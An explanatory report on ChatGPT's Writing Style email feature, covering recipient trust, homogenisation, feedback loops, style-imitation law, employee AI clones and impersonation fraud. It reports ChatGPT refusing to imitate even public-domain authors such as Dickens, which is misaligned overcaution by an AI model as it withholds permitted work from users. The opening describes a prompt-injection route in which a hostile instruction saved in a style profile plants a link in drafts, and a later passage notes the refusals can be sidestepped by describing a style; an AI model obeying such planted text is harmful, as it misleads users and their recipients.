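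Writing Style could increase the exposure by leading ChatGPT to read many messages unrelated to the current task. Sent messages are safer samples than received ones because the user wrote them, but quoted replies and shared documents can contain other people's text. If ChatGPT saved a hostile instruction as part of a style profile, it might affect every later draft, and a user checking for tone could overlook an unfamiliar link under the sign-off. There is no public report of this happening with Writing Style.

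OpenAI says it uses testing, monitoring, access controls and several layers of safeguards against prompt injection, but that these don't eliminate the risk. The safeguard users can see is the approval step, in which ChatGPT may show a card with the proposed action before it sends an email. The card protects users only if they read it. ChatGPT can also refuse some sensitive actions. The setting "Allow all actions" removes most of the approval prompts, and OpenAI labels it as carrying elevated risk.

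Approval matters most for tasks that start without the user. Work can run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so an outsider can trigger one by emailing the user. The task pauses if an action needs approval. Users who have Work draft replies in their own style as emails arrive are safer keeping that pause for anything it sends.

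## How do such drafts affect the people who receive and send them?

Recipients usually don't know whether ChatGPT wrote a message, but in most experiments on the subject, researchers tell participants. Professionals trust a manager less when they learn that AI wrote most of an email, and in many settings people are trusted somewhat less simply for saying they used AI. When nobody mentions AI, the same kind of AI help can make a writer seem slightly more trustworthy.

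AI drafts can also make senders' writing more alike and change what they say, often without their noticing. A learned style should make the writing somewhat less uniform, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce the changes in content.

### When recipients know that AI wrote the message

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman (2025) surveyed 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Each participant saw one of eight scenarios, according to *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025). The sender was either the participant or their supervisor, and AI's role ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt. Some participants also saw the prompt.

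The table shows the results for supervisors. The first row comes from Dolan and the other two from the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

| Participants who agreed that | AI gave light help | AI wrote most of it |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% |
| The supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| The message was professional | 95% | 69–73% |

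The 25% is for the version in which participants didn't see the prompt. If the eight groups were the same size, each had about 145 people, so a figure near 50% could be off by about 8 points. The differences in the table are much larger.

Participants did not find the heavily assisted emails less effective, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for such a message. But they thought less of the supervisor for it, and some called the supervisor lazy or dishonest. They were much more lenient about their own use of AI. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon explains that employees assume they would read through their own email and make it sound like themselves, but imagine that a manager would not take the time. People who are comfortable sending a draft are therefore poor judges of how the recipient would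 feel about it.

Cardon's other research found that people tolerate AI in routine messages but judge it more harshly in messages that take emotional effort, such as sympathy notes and performance reviews. Congratulations also take emotional effort, so the penalty for using AI in a meeting reminder is probably much smaller.

In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested a more ordinary work email, in which someone called JT argued for remote work. Participants read it and then learned who had written it. They rated JT's trustworthiness at 5.53 out of 7 when JT had written it alone, 5.38 when JT had used AI to refine it, and 4.11 when AI had written it without JT's help or oversight. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. In a social media post, however, using AI to refine the text lowered trust from 5.59 to 4.80. The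 study had 547 participants across both settings.

A Writing Style draft falls between light help and AI working alone. The consultant decides to send the message and normally checks it, but ChatGPT may have written every sentence. The study doesn't show which of the two recipients would consider such a draft closer to, and their view might depend on how much of the content the consultant specified.

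Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied the disclosure of AI use more broadly, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when it disclosed using AI in its advertisements, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed using AI. Trust also fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result.

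Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people see a behaviour as proper for someone in that role. Participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate also lost trust, but less of it. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, traces the concern to norms that assume a human did the work. If so, the loss of trust may shrink as AI becomes a normal part of office work, though nobody knows how quickly.

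These studies had different results for light AI help. Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even for proofreading, while Sahebi and colleagues found no clear penalty in work email. The difference may come from the tasks, because people already expect spelling and grammar tools in email, whereas a client pays a designer for the designer's own work. The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, compared different levels of detail and found that not every disclosure lowers readers' trust.

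### When the draft sounds like the sender

Outside an experiment, recipients have to guess whether AI wrote a message. They may notice an "I hope this email finds you well" from someone who normally starts with "quick one", or punctuation that is suddenly perfect. A good imitation of the sender's style removes these clues, and a short email may contain few others.

People also tend to assume that a human wrote what they read. Sahebi and colleagues told participants who had written a text, then immediately asked them who had written it. Of those told that AI alone wrote it, 22% answered incorrectly, and about three-quarters of these said a human had. Some were probably not paying attention, but recipients of real email aren't told whether AI wrote it.

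*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI assistance changes readers' impressions of writers and their text when the readers don't know AI was involved. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version, which the writers could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs. On scales of 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points friendlier, and their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative.

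A later experiment used money to measure trust. In each round, 802 new readers received 20p and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph. They knew the writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it. On average, readers gave 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers. The increase was 2.49p where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but only 0.58p where it had changed little.

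If these results carry over to email, Writing Style would help senders avoid the penalty for obvious AI text. But because a faithful imitation aims to change little, they would also lose most of the extra trust that comes from seeming more confident and better informed than usual. Some users may prefer a more flattering draft. When Röttger and colleagues selected AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's own position, writers preferred the AI version to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. That study tested political positions, but the same could happen with style.

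Whether a learned style solves the trust problem depends on what recipients object to. If they dislike generic prose, a draft in the consultant's own style is an improvement. But Cardon and Coman's participants found the heavily assisted emails effective and still thought less of the sender. They seem to have objected mainly to the sender's lack of effort, which a better imitation of the sender's style only makes harder to notice.

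In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people were also trusted less when somebody else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. Suppose Priya's mother dies, and ChatGPT ends the consultant's note of sympathy with "cheers, J" because most of the consultant's emails end that way. Priya may realise that the consultant didn't write the note, or at least didn't read it. She might be angrier about a note that imitates the consultant than about a stiff, generic one, since the imitation looks more like an attempt to deceive her, but none of these experiments tested that.

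Undisclosed drafts can also hurt people who write their own messages. Suppose ten managers each send a warm thank-you note, but four let ChatGPT write theirs without giving it any thought. If employees know the proportion but can't tell the notes apart, they can be only 60% confident that any given note took effort, so the six managers who wrote their own get less credit than they deserve. Cardon expects something like this, with scepticism growing as AI text becomes indistinguishable from human writing.

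### Should the sender say so?

People who see no need to disclose AI's help often compare it to a secretary, a ghostwriter or autocomplete. Several participants in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison after AI had written postcards for them, and one pointed out that nobody declares having used Word. On this view, the recipient needs to know only that the sender endorses the message. For example, if the consultant approves a draft that moves a call to Friday, they have agreed to Friday, whoever wrote the sentence.

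The best reply is that these practices mislead few people because everyone knows about them. Listeners expect a president to have speechwriters, but most people would feel differently if they learned that a friend's secretary had written the friend's condolence letter in the friend's style. Autocomplete is also a weak comparison, since it usually offers a few words while the sender is still writing. People could come to expect AI drafts too, and some of Sahebi and colleagues' participants thought that disclosure would soon be pointless because everyone uses AI. But recipients could then no longer take a personal style as a sign that anyone had put effort into a message.

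One reason to disclose ChatGPT's role is that a note can mislead Priya even if every sentence in it is true. A note in the consultant's own style used to be reasonable evidence that the consultant had stopped to think about her, because writing it took time. ChatGPT can produce the same note in seconds, so Priya will probably think she received more attention than she did.

However, whether someone typed a message themselves doesn't show how much thought they gave it. They may spend ten minutes deciding what to tell Priya and leave the phrasing to ChatGPT, or type "thinking of you" out of habit. Sahebi and colleagues point out that the penalty for disclosing AI use falls unfairly on people who use it because they are writing in a second language. They also warn that people could discredit someone by falsely accusing them of writing with AI.

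That reply is a good defence of the person who spent ten minutes, but not of someone who asked for "something nice to Priya" and pressed send. The main concern is whether the recipient would draw a false conclusion that they care about. Priya is unlikely to care who phrased an email about Friday's call, so it needs no label. She probably would care who wrote a note about her mother's death, so the consultant should write it themselves, or at least decide what it says and check every line. The same goes for apologies, praise and performance reviews. If a recipient asks whether AI wrote a message, the sender should answer truthfully.

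A sender who volunteers that they used AI may be judged more harshly for it. Sahebi and colleagues' participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7 and predicted that disclosure would barely affect their opinion of a text. But disclosure did lower their ratings of JT, at least when AI had written everything. The researchers call this the disclosure paradox. They inferred it by comparing participants' general attitudes with their reactions to one message, so it is less firmly established than the drop in ratings.

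Employers can reduce the burden on individuals by setting a common rule. In an article published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann discuss whether to leave disclosure to each person or require it of everyone. They also recommend making AI use a normal and legitimate part of work. A consultant who works alone could tell clients once about using AI for routine email. These studies did not test such a general notice, but it would make later discovery less of a shock.

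### Whether senders feel that the text is theirs

Draxler and colleagues also tested whether people feel more ownership of AI text written in their own style. In July 2022, thirty participants answered 18 writing prompts and supplied five older texts. They then produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited an AI draft for another, chose the third from three AI drafts, and had to accept an AI draft unchanged for the last.

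For half the participants, the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 on each person's writing. The other half received postcards written by ordinary GPT-3, although the researchers told them these were personalised too. Participants then uploaded all four postcards to a website and filled in the author's name.

In a study by Draxler and colleagues, most of the 30 participants felt that the AI-written postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet for each way of using the AI, only six or seven participants named it as an author. The researchers call this gap the AI Ghostwriter Effect. Fine-tuning the AI on a person's own writing made no measurable difference to how much they felt the text was theirs.

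This is weak evidence that a learned style has no effect on ownership. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation, and the researchers' analysis favoured "no difference" by just 2.4 to 1. The personalisation was also modest: on a measure of word similarity to the participants' own writing, the fine-tuned postcards scored 0.77 and the ordinary ones 0.72. A recent model with access to a whole mailbox might match a person's style much more closely, and people might then react differently.

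Writing Style could increase users' sense of control over a draft by matching their voice, or reduce it by leaving them less to edit. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, cite earlier research suggesting that people feel more in control when AI suggestions reflect their own voice. In Draxler and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more in control also felt more ownership of the text. But participants felt more in control when they edited text than when they accepted a finished postcard, and a good imitation needs less editing.

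A second experiment, in December 2022, compared AI with a human ghostwriter. Each of 96 people received two postcards. The researchers said that AI had written one and a person called Sasha had written the other, though GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose each postcard's author from a list, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha.

The share of participants who credited the AI was about three times as high as in the first experiment, where people had to type a name into an empty box. The experiments differed in other ways, but the list probably helped by showing people that they could name the AI. An email program could similarly offer an optional line such as "drafted with ChatGPT". OpenAI has not described such an option for Writing Style.

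### Does a learned style stop people from sounding alike?

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some participants wrote without AI suggestions, while the others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

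With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Both groups moved closer to the other's natural writing, but the Indian participants moved further. The researchers found that AI had not simply corrected more grammar mistakes in the Indian texts.

The similarity measure mixes content with style, and some of the change was in content. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The email is a better test of style because everyone made the same request. A program that guessed whether the writer was Indian or American was right 82.9% of the time for emails written without AI, but only 60% for emails written with it. Always guessing "Indian" in the AI group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the program could hardly tell the two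 apart. It had only 65 emails to work with, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that AI may push people towards a direct, informal tone in cultures where superiors expect formality. Suppose the consultant has a colleague in Mumbai who always opens emails to senior clients with a formal greeting and a sentence of thanks. A generic draft might leave out both, and the client could find that disrespectful.

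Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking users to upload writing samples so that AI can adapt to each person. Writing Style does much the same through connected apps, so it should help to some extent. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the idea, but Röttger and colleagues have some indirect evidence for it. When a model was given only how strongly a writer agreed with a statement, its paragraph changed readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points. When it rewrote the writer's own paragraph, the change was 4.8 points. However, the writer's paragraph contained their arguments as well as their style, so it is unclear how much the style alone contributed.

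The effect is unlikely to disappear, because models keep many of their own writing patterns even when they have samples to copy, as GPT 5.2 did in Gupta and Ishihara's test. Drafts for the colleague in Mumbai might regain the formal greeting, which is easy to copy, but still put the request and the reasons for it in the model's usual order.

Not everyone wants to keep their own style. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI helped most when writers otherwise made a weak impression. It raised the perceived confidence of writers near the bottom by 18.3 points and of those near the top by only 2.6. It also roughly quadrupled the odds that readers would take the writer for a native English speaker. Someone who worries that clients judge their English may prefer the generic draft, and Writing Style would serve them worse if it copied their hesitant phrasing too closely.

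### When a draft changes what the sender says

AI suggestions can also influence opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

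Bhat and colleagues studied how this happens, using a similar assistant. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they thought. People considered whether they agreed with the AI's points and then built on those, instead of coming up with their own. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control, because they could always change the text.

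Both studies used GPT-3-based assistants designed to favor one side, so ordinary drafts should have a weaker effect. But Röttger and colleagues used ordinary assistants, and readers still saw the writers' political views as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. When asked, writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect didn't reliably change how often they edited the drafts or preferred them to their own writing. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either.

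A learned style probably won't reduce this influence, since it affects how a message sounds and the problem is in the content. It could increase the influence, because a sentence that sounds like the consultant is easier to mistake for the consultant's own view. None of these three studies tested a learned style, so this is a guess.

In office email, a draft is more likely to change what users commit to than their political opinions. Suppose a client asks for a discount, and the consultant tells Work only to "reply to this". The draft reads "happy to do 10%, cheers, J". The consultant hadn't decided whether to give a discount, but 10% seems reasonable and the email sounds like them, so they send it. If they had first decided to refuse and asked Work to decline politely, they would have noticed at once that this draft was wrong. Deciding before reading a draft is sensible with any AI writing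 tool, but it matters more when the style gives the user no reason to stop.

### When drafts become writing samples

Once the consultant sends a draft, it is saved in the sent folder with their other emails. If Writing Style later learns from that folder, it will partly be learning from ChatGPT's writing. Agarwal and colleagues describe a larger version of this loop, in which people publish AI-influenced text and companies train future models on it. The loop can move much faster for one person because their archive is small.

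Editing would weaken the loop, but people may not edit much. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit each AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and the writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, usually by a few words. People may edit more carefully when writing to real clients than in an online study.

Suppose the consultant starts with 1,000 emails they wrote themselves. They now send 100 a month, of which Work drafts 60, and they send those drafts unchanged. After $t$ months, the share of AI text in the archive is

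$$s_t = \frac{60t}{1000 + 100t}$$

The share grows faster if the system learns only from recent emails, which it might do to keep up with changes in the user's style:

| Months | AI share of the whole archive | AI share of the latest 300 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 60% |
| 12 | 33% | 60% |
| 24 | 42% | 60% |

The whole archive also approaches 60% eventually, but the latest 300 emails get there in three months.

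AI text in the samples would do no harm if the imitation were perfect. But suppose the consultant uses "quick one" in 20% of their own emails, and the system uses the phrase 1.25 times as often as it finds it in the samples. The first drafts will contain it 25% of the time, which the consultant may not notice. If the system learns again from the latest 300 emails every three months, the share of samples with the phrase changes from $r_n$ to

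$$r_{n+1} = 0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.6 \times 1.25\,r_n$$

The first term covers the emails the consultant still writes, and the second covers the drafts. After a year, "quick one" appears in 28% of the samples and 35% of new drafts. The share of drafts containing it eventually levels off at 40%, twice the consultant's own rate. If the system had kept using the original samples, the share of drafts would have stayed at 25%.

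The loop can also make a habit fade. If a system used the phrase only 0.75 times as often as it appeared in the emails it learned from, the rate would start at 15% and fall to about 11%. Over time, the drafts would exaggerate some of the consultant's habits and lose others, without any single email looking odd. The consultant's own emails might drift the same way if the consultant picks up habits from reading the drafts all day.

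OpenAI could prevent much of this by excluding emails that Work drafted, or by giving more weight to passages the user rewrote. It has not said whether Writing Style does either. Excluding Work's drafts would not remove text from Gmail's "Help me write", Copilot or an ordinary chat, because nothing in the sent folder reliably marks it. Using only older emails would help, but many people were already using AI for email before September 2026. A user who makes a style guide by hand can choose emails they remember writing themselves.

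## When is it acceptable or lawful to copy someone's writing style?

In July 2026, testers found that ChatGPT refused to imitate the exact style of well-known authors. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Work would learn to write like its users. The users agree to this and the authors haven't, but consent accounts for only part of what the testers saw.

The law generally doesn't protect a writing style in itself. Legally, it matters more whose texts someone copied to learn the style and whose name appears on the result.

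### ChatGPT's refusal to imitate authors

ChatGPT's limits on imitating authors seem to have become stricter within two weeks. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), the research outlet No Latency published an audit on 15 July of 35 responses from five chatbots, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but imitated dead ones. By 27 July, the technology site Ars Technica had found that ChatGPT also avoided requests to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway.

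ChatGPT's refusals to imitate famous authors are mild. When Ars Technica asked for a scene in the style of the horror writer Stephen King, ChatGPT said it couldn't closely imitate King's voice and offered an original piece about small-town dread. *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Fast Company test in which ChatGPT declined to imitate John Steinbeck, then wrote a 750-word story about the Depression anyway. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* reported a similar answer for Agatha Christie and called it more of a disclaimer than a firm refusal. Users may also be able to avoid the refusal by describing the style without naming the author.

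It is hard to tell what rule ChatGPT follows. It told Engadget that Christie's works were still under copyright, and The Next Web inferred that OpenAI now protects any author still in copyright. That rule would fit the results in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026), where ChatGPT refused to rewrite the *Odyssey* in King's style but was willing to do so in Shakespeare's and Christopher Marlowe's. However, it doesn't explain the refusal to imitate Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose novels anyone can republish. SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers* adds that ChatGPT refused to imitate the Malaysian writer Ahadiat Akashah but still imitated three other living Malaysian writers.

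Some of this may be chance, because the testers tried few prompts and ChatGPT's answers vary. ChatGPT's explanation is also weak evidence of OpenAI's policy, since the reason a model gives for a refusal can be plausible but wrong. OpenAI has not explained the change. The Next Web found no rule against imitating authors in the December version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, by contrast, already declined to copy living artists.

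Other companies have made different choices. In No Latency's audit, Google's Gemini imitated living authors without comment, Claude and Copilot did so with caveats, and Perplexity refused.

### Does consent explain the difference?

Consent would be a good reason to treat Writing Style differently from imitating King, since users who set it up are asking for their own style and King hasn't agreed to let ChatGPT users write as him. But consent doesn't appear to be OpenAI's rule. If it were, ChatGPT would have no reason to mention copyright, and it would refuse to imitate both Shakespeare and Dickens, since neither can agree.

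The risk of lawsuits is a better explanation. George R.R. Martin and other novelists have been suing OpenAI since 2023, while Writing Style's users are unlikely to sue over drafts they asked for. Hajdari also points to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. That case was over pirated books, not style, but it showed how expensive authors' claims can be.

Writing Style doesn't guarantee consent either. A user can connect any account they can sign in to, including one whose emails they didn't write. An assistant who runs a manager's mailbox could get drafts in the manager's style. A user might also ask Work to write like a colleague whose Slack messages it can read. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether it would refuse. The Malaysian results suggest that refusals depend on which names the model treats as famous, so it probably wouldn't refuse to imitate an ordinary colleague.

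People often copy each other's writing styles without permission, and usually nobody minds. Students write pastiches, and new account managers read their predecessors' emails to learn how the firm writes to clients. Defenders of AI imitation can argue that a model does the same thing.

The main objection is that a model can copy a style so cheaply. Law professor Robert Brauneis, quoted by The Next Web, says that nobody could previously imitate the style of individual creators so well at so low a cost. The fine-tuned imitations by Chakrabarty and colleagues cost less than $300 per author. A service that writes a Salman Rushdie pastiche for every reader might threaten Rushdie's income in a way that a student who spends a month on one does not.

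This objection is weak for office email, because nobody buys the consultant's emails. The harm comes from readers believing the consultant wrote or approved something. A colleague who starts saying "quick one" harms nobody. But if the colleague writes to clients from a shared "projects" address in the consultant's style, and lets them assume the consultant is answering, they need the consultant's permission.

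### What copyright protects

US copyright protects the particular way an author expresses something, but not ideas or methods. Anyone may write short, plain sentences about an old fisherman, but they may not republish pages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* while it is in copyright. Anyone may also write in lower case, put the decision in the first sentence and end with "cheers". Phrases such as "quick one" are too short for copyright. A long, original email can be protected, so a draft that reused several of its paragraphs might infringe copyright.

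The boundary is less clear when an imitation closely resembles a particular work. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a federal court in New York found that a film poster infringed the artist Saul Steinberg's copyright in a *New Yorker* cover. The court called style one ingredient of expression. But the poster also copied details of the drawing, including individual buildings, so the case doesn't give artists or writers a right to a style they use across many works.

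These rules apply to the finished text. A company usually has to copy an author's existing texts to produce an imitation, and the law treats that copying separately. AI companies in the US defend it as fair use, an exception that depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the originals. The Register's *AI does a better job of ripping off the style* reported that academics see the results of Chakrabarty and colleagues as a reason for courts to reconsider that defense. If readers prefer a fine-tuned model's passages to those of skilled human imitators, the model's output could plausibly take sales from the author whose texts it was trained on.

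The counterargument is that copyright has never protected authors from competitors with a similar style, so sales of a new book that copies no protected expression are ordinary competition. The two sides therefore disagree about whether harm from lawful text can make the copying used to produce it unlawful. The answer matters a lot to novelists but much less to employees, because employers normally own the copyright in emails written for work.

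The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, asks writers for more restraint than the law requires. In its guidance, it tells them not to use AI to mimic other people's distinctive styles and warns that doing so could lead to claims for unfair competition or infringement.

### When an imitation uses someone's name

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Federal trademark law also allows claims for false endorsement, where a seller wrongly suggests that somebody supports a product. Neither protects style in itself, but an imitation can violate these laws if it exploits a person's identity.

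The best-known precedent concerns a singing voice. Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, so the advertising agency hired another singer to imitate her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let Midler's claim go ahead, but limited its ruling to deliberate imitations of a distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product. No court seems to have extended the ruling to prose. A lawyer could argue that a famous prose style deserves the same protection, but few writers are recognisable from a paragraph.

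A current lawsuit over the writing tool Grammarly is more about names than style. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, paying users of its "expert review" tool could get AI feedback "inspired" by people such as King and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as less famous academics, some of them dead. None of the people listed seem to have given permission.

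The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (2026) describes the case as a proposed class action and says Angwin learned of the "Expert Review" tool from another journalist's reporting. According to *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*, the complaint accuses the company of using hundreds of experts' names and published work to produce advice they never gave. In *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026), Angwin also says the edits made sentences worse and more complex.

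These reports describe allegations, and Grammarly's withdrawal of the tool doesn't establish that it was unlawful. Even a win for Angwin might do little to clarify whether copying a style is lawful, because the use of her name is central to the complaint. Grammarly could have offered the same advice under the heading "investigative journalism" with much less legal risk.

The difference is easier to see with office examples. These are likely positions under US law, not firm rules:

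| What happens | Name on the message | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant uses Writing Style | The consultant's | No dispute over style |
| A colleague copies the consultant's habits | The colleague's | Usually lawful |
| An assistant drafts for a manager who has agreed | The manager's | Ordinary business practice |
| An assistant does so secretly to approve a payment | The manager's | Probably fraud |
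| A company advertises emails "by" a famous writer | The writer's | Publicity or false-endorsement claim |

The colleague in the second row may still break data-protection rules by collecting the consultant's messages, even if the finished email is lawful.

### Can an employer keep using a former employee's style?

Suppose an account manager called Dana leaves a company. The company still has Dana's work mailbox and could have a model write to Dana's old clients in Dana's style. It could do this without Writing Style, using a style guide made from the old emails. OpenAI has not said what happens to a learned style when an employer closes someone's ChatGPT account.

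A games company in Shandong, China, built an AI replica of a departed human resources specialist from her chat logs, work documents and professional habits, according to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026). The replica answers routine questions, drafts meeting invitations and makes spreadsheets, though a colleague called it "a bit dumb". The specialist had agreed to be copied and found it "kind of fun".

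The case attracted attention because of colleague.skill, a free tool that appeared on 30 March 2026. Hou (2026) reported in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that Zhou Tianyi of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory developed it in four hours. A user uploads a former colleague's chat logs, reports and presentations, and the tool turns them into a "skill" that an AI agent uses to imitate how the colleague worked and communicated. Nobody has to train a model, so such a replica is easy to make and keep.

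Chinese experts disagree about how clear the law is. *AI replicas of workers spark debate on cyber immortality* (Chen Meiling, 2026) quotes the lawyer Meng Zedong, who says that designs and technical plans belong to the company but an employee's communication habits are part of their privacy. The law professor Wang Yegang says that people who have been replicated can demand an apology, compensation and the destruction of the model. Another lawyer, Fu Jian, warned that training an AI on such data without proper consent could bring up to seven years in prison. But Chen Tianhao, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, told Hou that this is a grey area and that companies and employees should settle ownership by contract.

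None of these opinions is a court ruling. Pak (2026) reports in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* that a court in Hangzhou sided with a senior tech worker whose company had replaced him with AI, but that dispute was about losing a job, not about copying a style.

Employees with a good claim may also struggle to prove it. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) says that AI output in a recognisable person's voice or style may violate personality rights under China's Civil Code, but that showing a company trained a model on a particular employee's data is extremely difficult. Li Yao, a former video editor, spends evenings looking for advertisements that use a clone of her voice. When a platform deletes one, others soon replace it. A writing style would be even harder to trace, because few people could recognise Dana from a two-line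 email.

China's new AI rules may not help much. Its rules on AI that simulates a person's communication style for emotional interaction exclude work assistants, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Separate draft rules on "digital virtual humans" may require consent to use a person's identifiable traits, according to a commentary on Mondaq. But Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* describes the draft as covering services to the public, so it might not apply to a replica that only Dana's former colleagues use.

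The law is no clearer elsewhere. Andrew Bratt, an employment lawyer at the Canadian firm Gowling WLG, writes that employers generally own what employees produce at work, but that the law has not decided whether an employer may keep using an employee's "digital twin" after the employee leaves. In the UK, *AI 'digital Twins' In The Workplace* (Brennan, 2026) says that very few employment contracts deal with AI trained on an employee's behaviour. An employee who refuses to help build a twin is unlikely to be in fundamental breach of contract unless the contract clearly requires cooperation.

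*The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning* (Yang Chen, 2026) gives the most pessimistic assessment. Yang Chen argues that employees have a "rights mirage": they seem to have many rights to rely on, including privacy, copyright, publicity rights and contract, but each mostly fails to protect them. Copyright often favours the employer, publicity rights rarely cover an ordinary person's working identity, and employees may formally consent in a contract because they have less bargaining power. The article recommends notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, and compensation, rather than a ban.

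Consent is a weak safeguard if employees can't realistically refuse. Workers' Daily's *My Work Experience Was Developed Into a Skill Package* describes a Beijing internet company that required staff in core departments to keep adding their experience to AI agents that would imitate how they work. Some employees resist quietly. Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager, made a tool that rewrites such material so that it still looks complete but is no longer useful. When China Daily entered advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific scene, the tool changed it to say that openings can take different forms.

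Cullen and Li (2025) found similar behaviour in a survey experiment with full-time workers in the US, who held back expertise once they knew an employer could use it to train AI. The workers' preferred solution was for each person to own their data. In the researchers' economic model, this stops people from holding back but can leave all of them worse off, because when one worker sells their data, the employer gains bargaining power over the others. If Dana agrees to a replica, the account managers who stay may find it harder to ask for a raise. Dana's consent means the company has not wronged Dana, but the practice may still be bad for employees in general.

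A replica can also harm Dana directly. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) points out that people may take a replica's output as the views of the person it imitates, who usually can't correct it. If the replica promises a client a discount that the company later refuses, the client may blame Dana, who might by then be trying to win that client for a new employer.

The company can probably keep Dana's work emails as business records and look up what Dana promised a client. It is much harder to justify sending new emails under Dana's name, because clients would think Dana still worked there. Imitating Dana's style under a successor's name falls between the two. Bratt advises employers to use employees' data only in proportion to a legitimate business purpose. That purpose is weakest for style, since the company needs to know that a client's budget closes in March but doesn't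 need Dana's jokes or sign-off to serve the client.

Employers and employees could settle most of this in advance. A contract could let the company keep the correspondence but require it to delete any style profile when the employee leaves and never send new messages in their name. An employer that wants more could ask for it separately and pay for it. Legal experts in Ynet News' *AI 'worker' cloned from real employee sparks backlash* say that a company needs separate, paid permission to replicate someone's personality or style, even if it holds the data.

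### Impersonation

People recognise a genuine message partly by its familiar style. Suppose Priya receives an email from the consultant's real address: "quick one, we've changed banks, can you use the new account this month? cheers, J". If a criminal sent it, it is fraud whether or not the style is right, but the style may affect whether Priya pays.

Criminals were making money from this kind of fraud before they could copy styles well. In 2024, the FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, which is fraud through hacked or imitated business accounts. Reported losses were about $2.8 billion. These figures don't show how often criminals used AI.

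The evidence that AI can write persuasive scam emails is better. In a 2024 experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% of those sent emails that AI had written using public information about them clicked a link. Emails by human experts did equally well, and a generic scam email got 12%. The emails didn't imitate anyone the participants knew, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a familiar style would add. The models it used are also now old.

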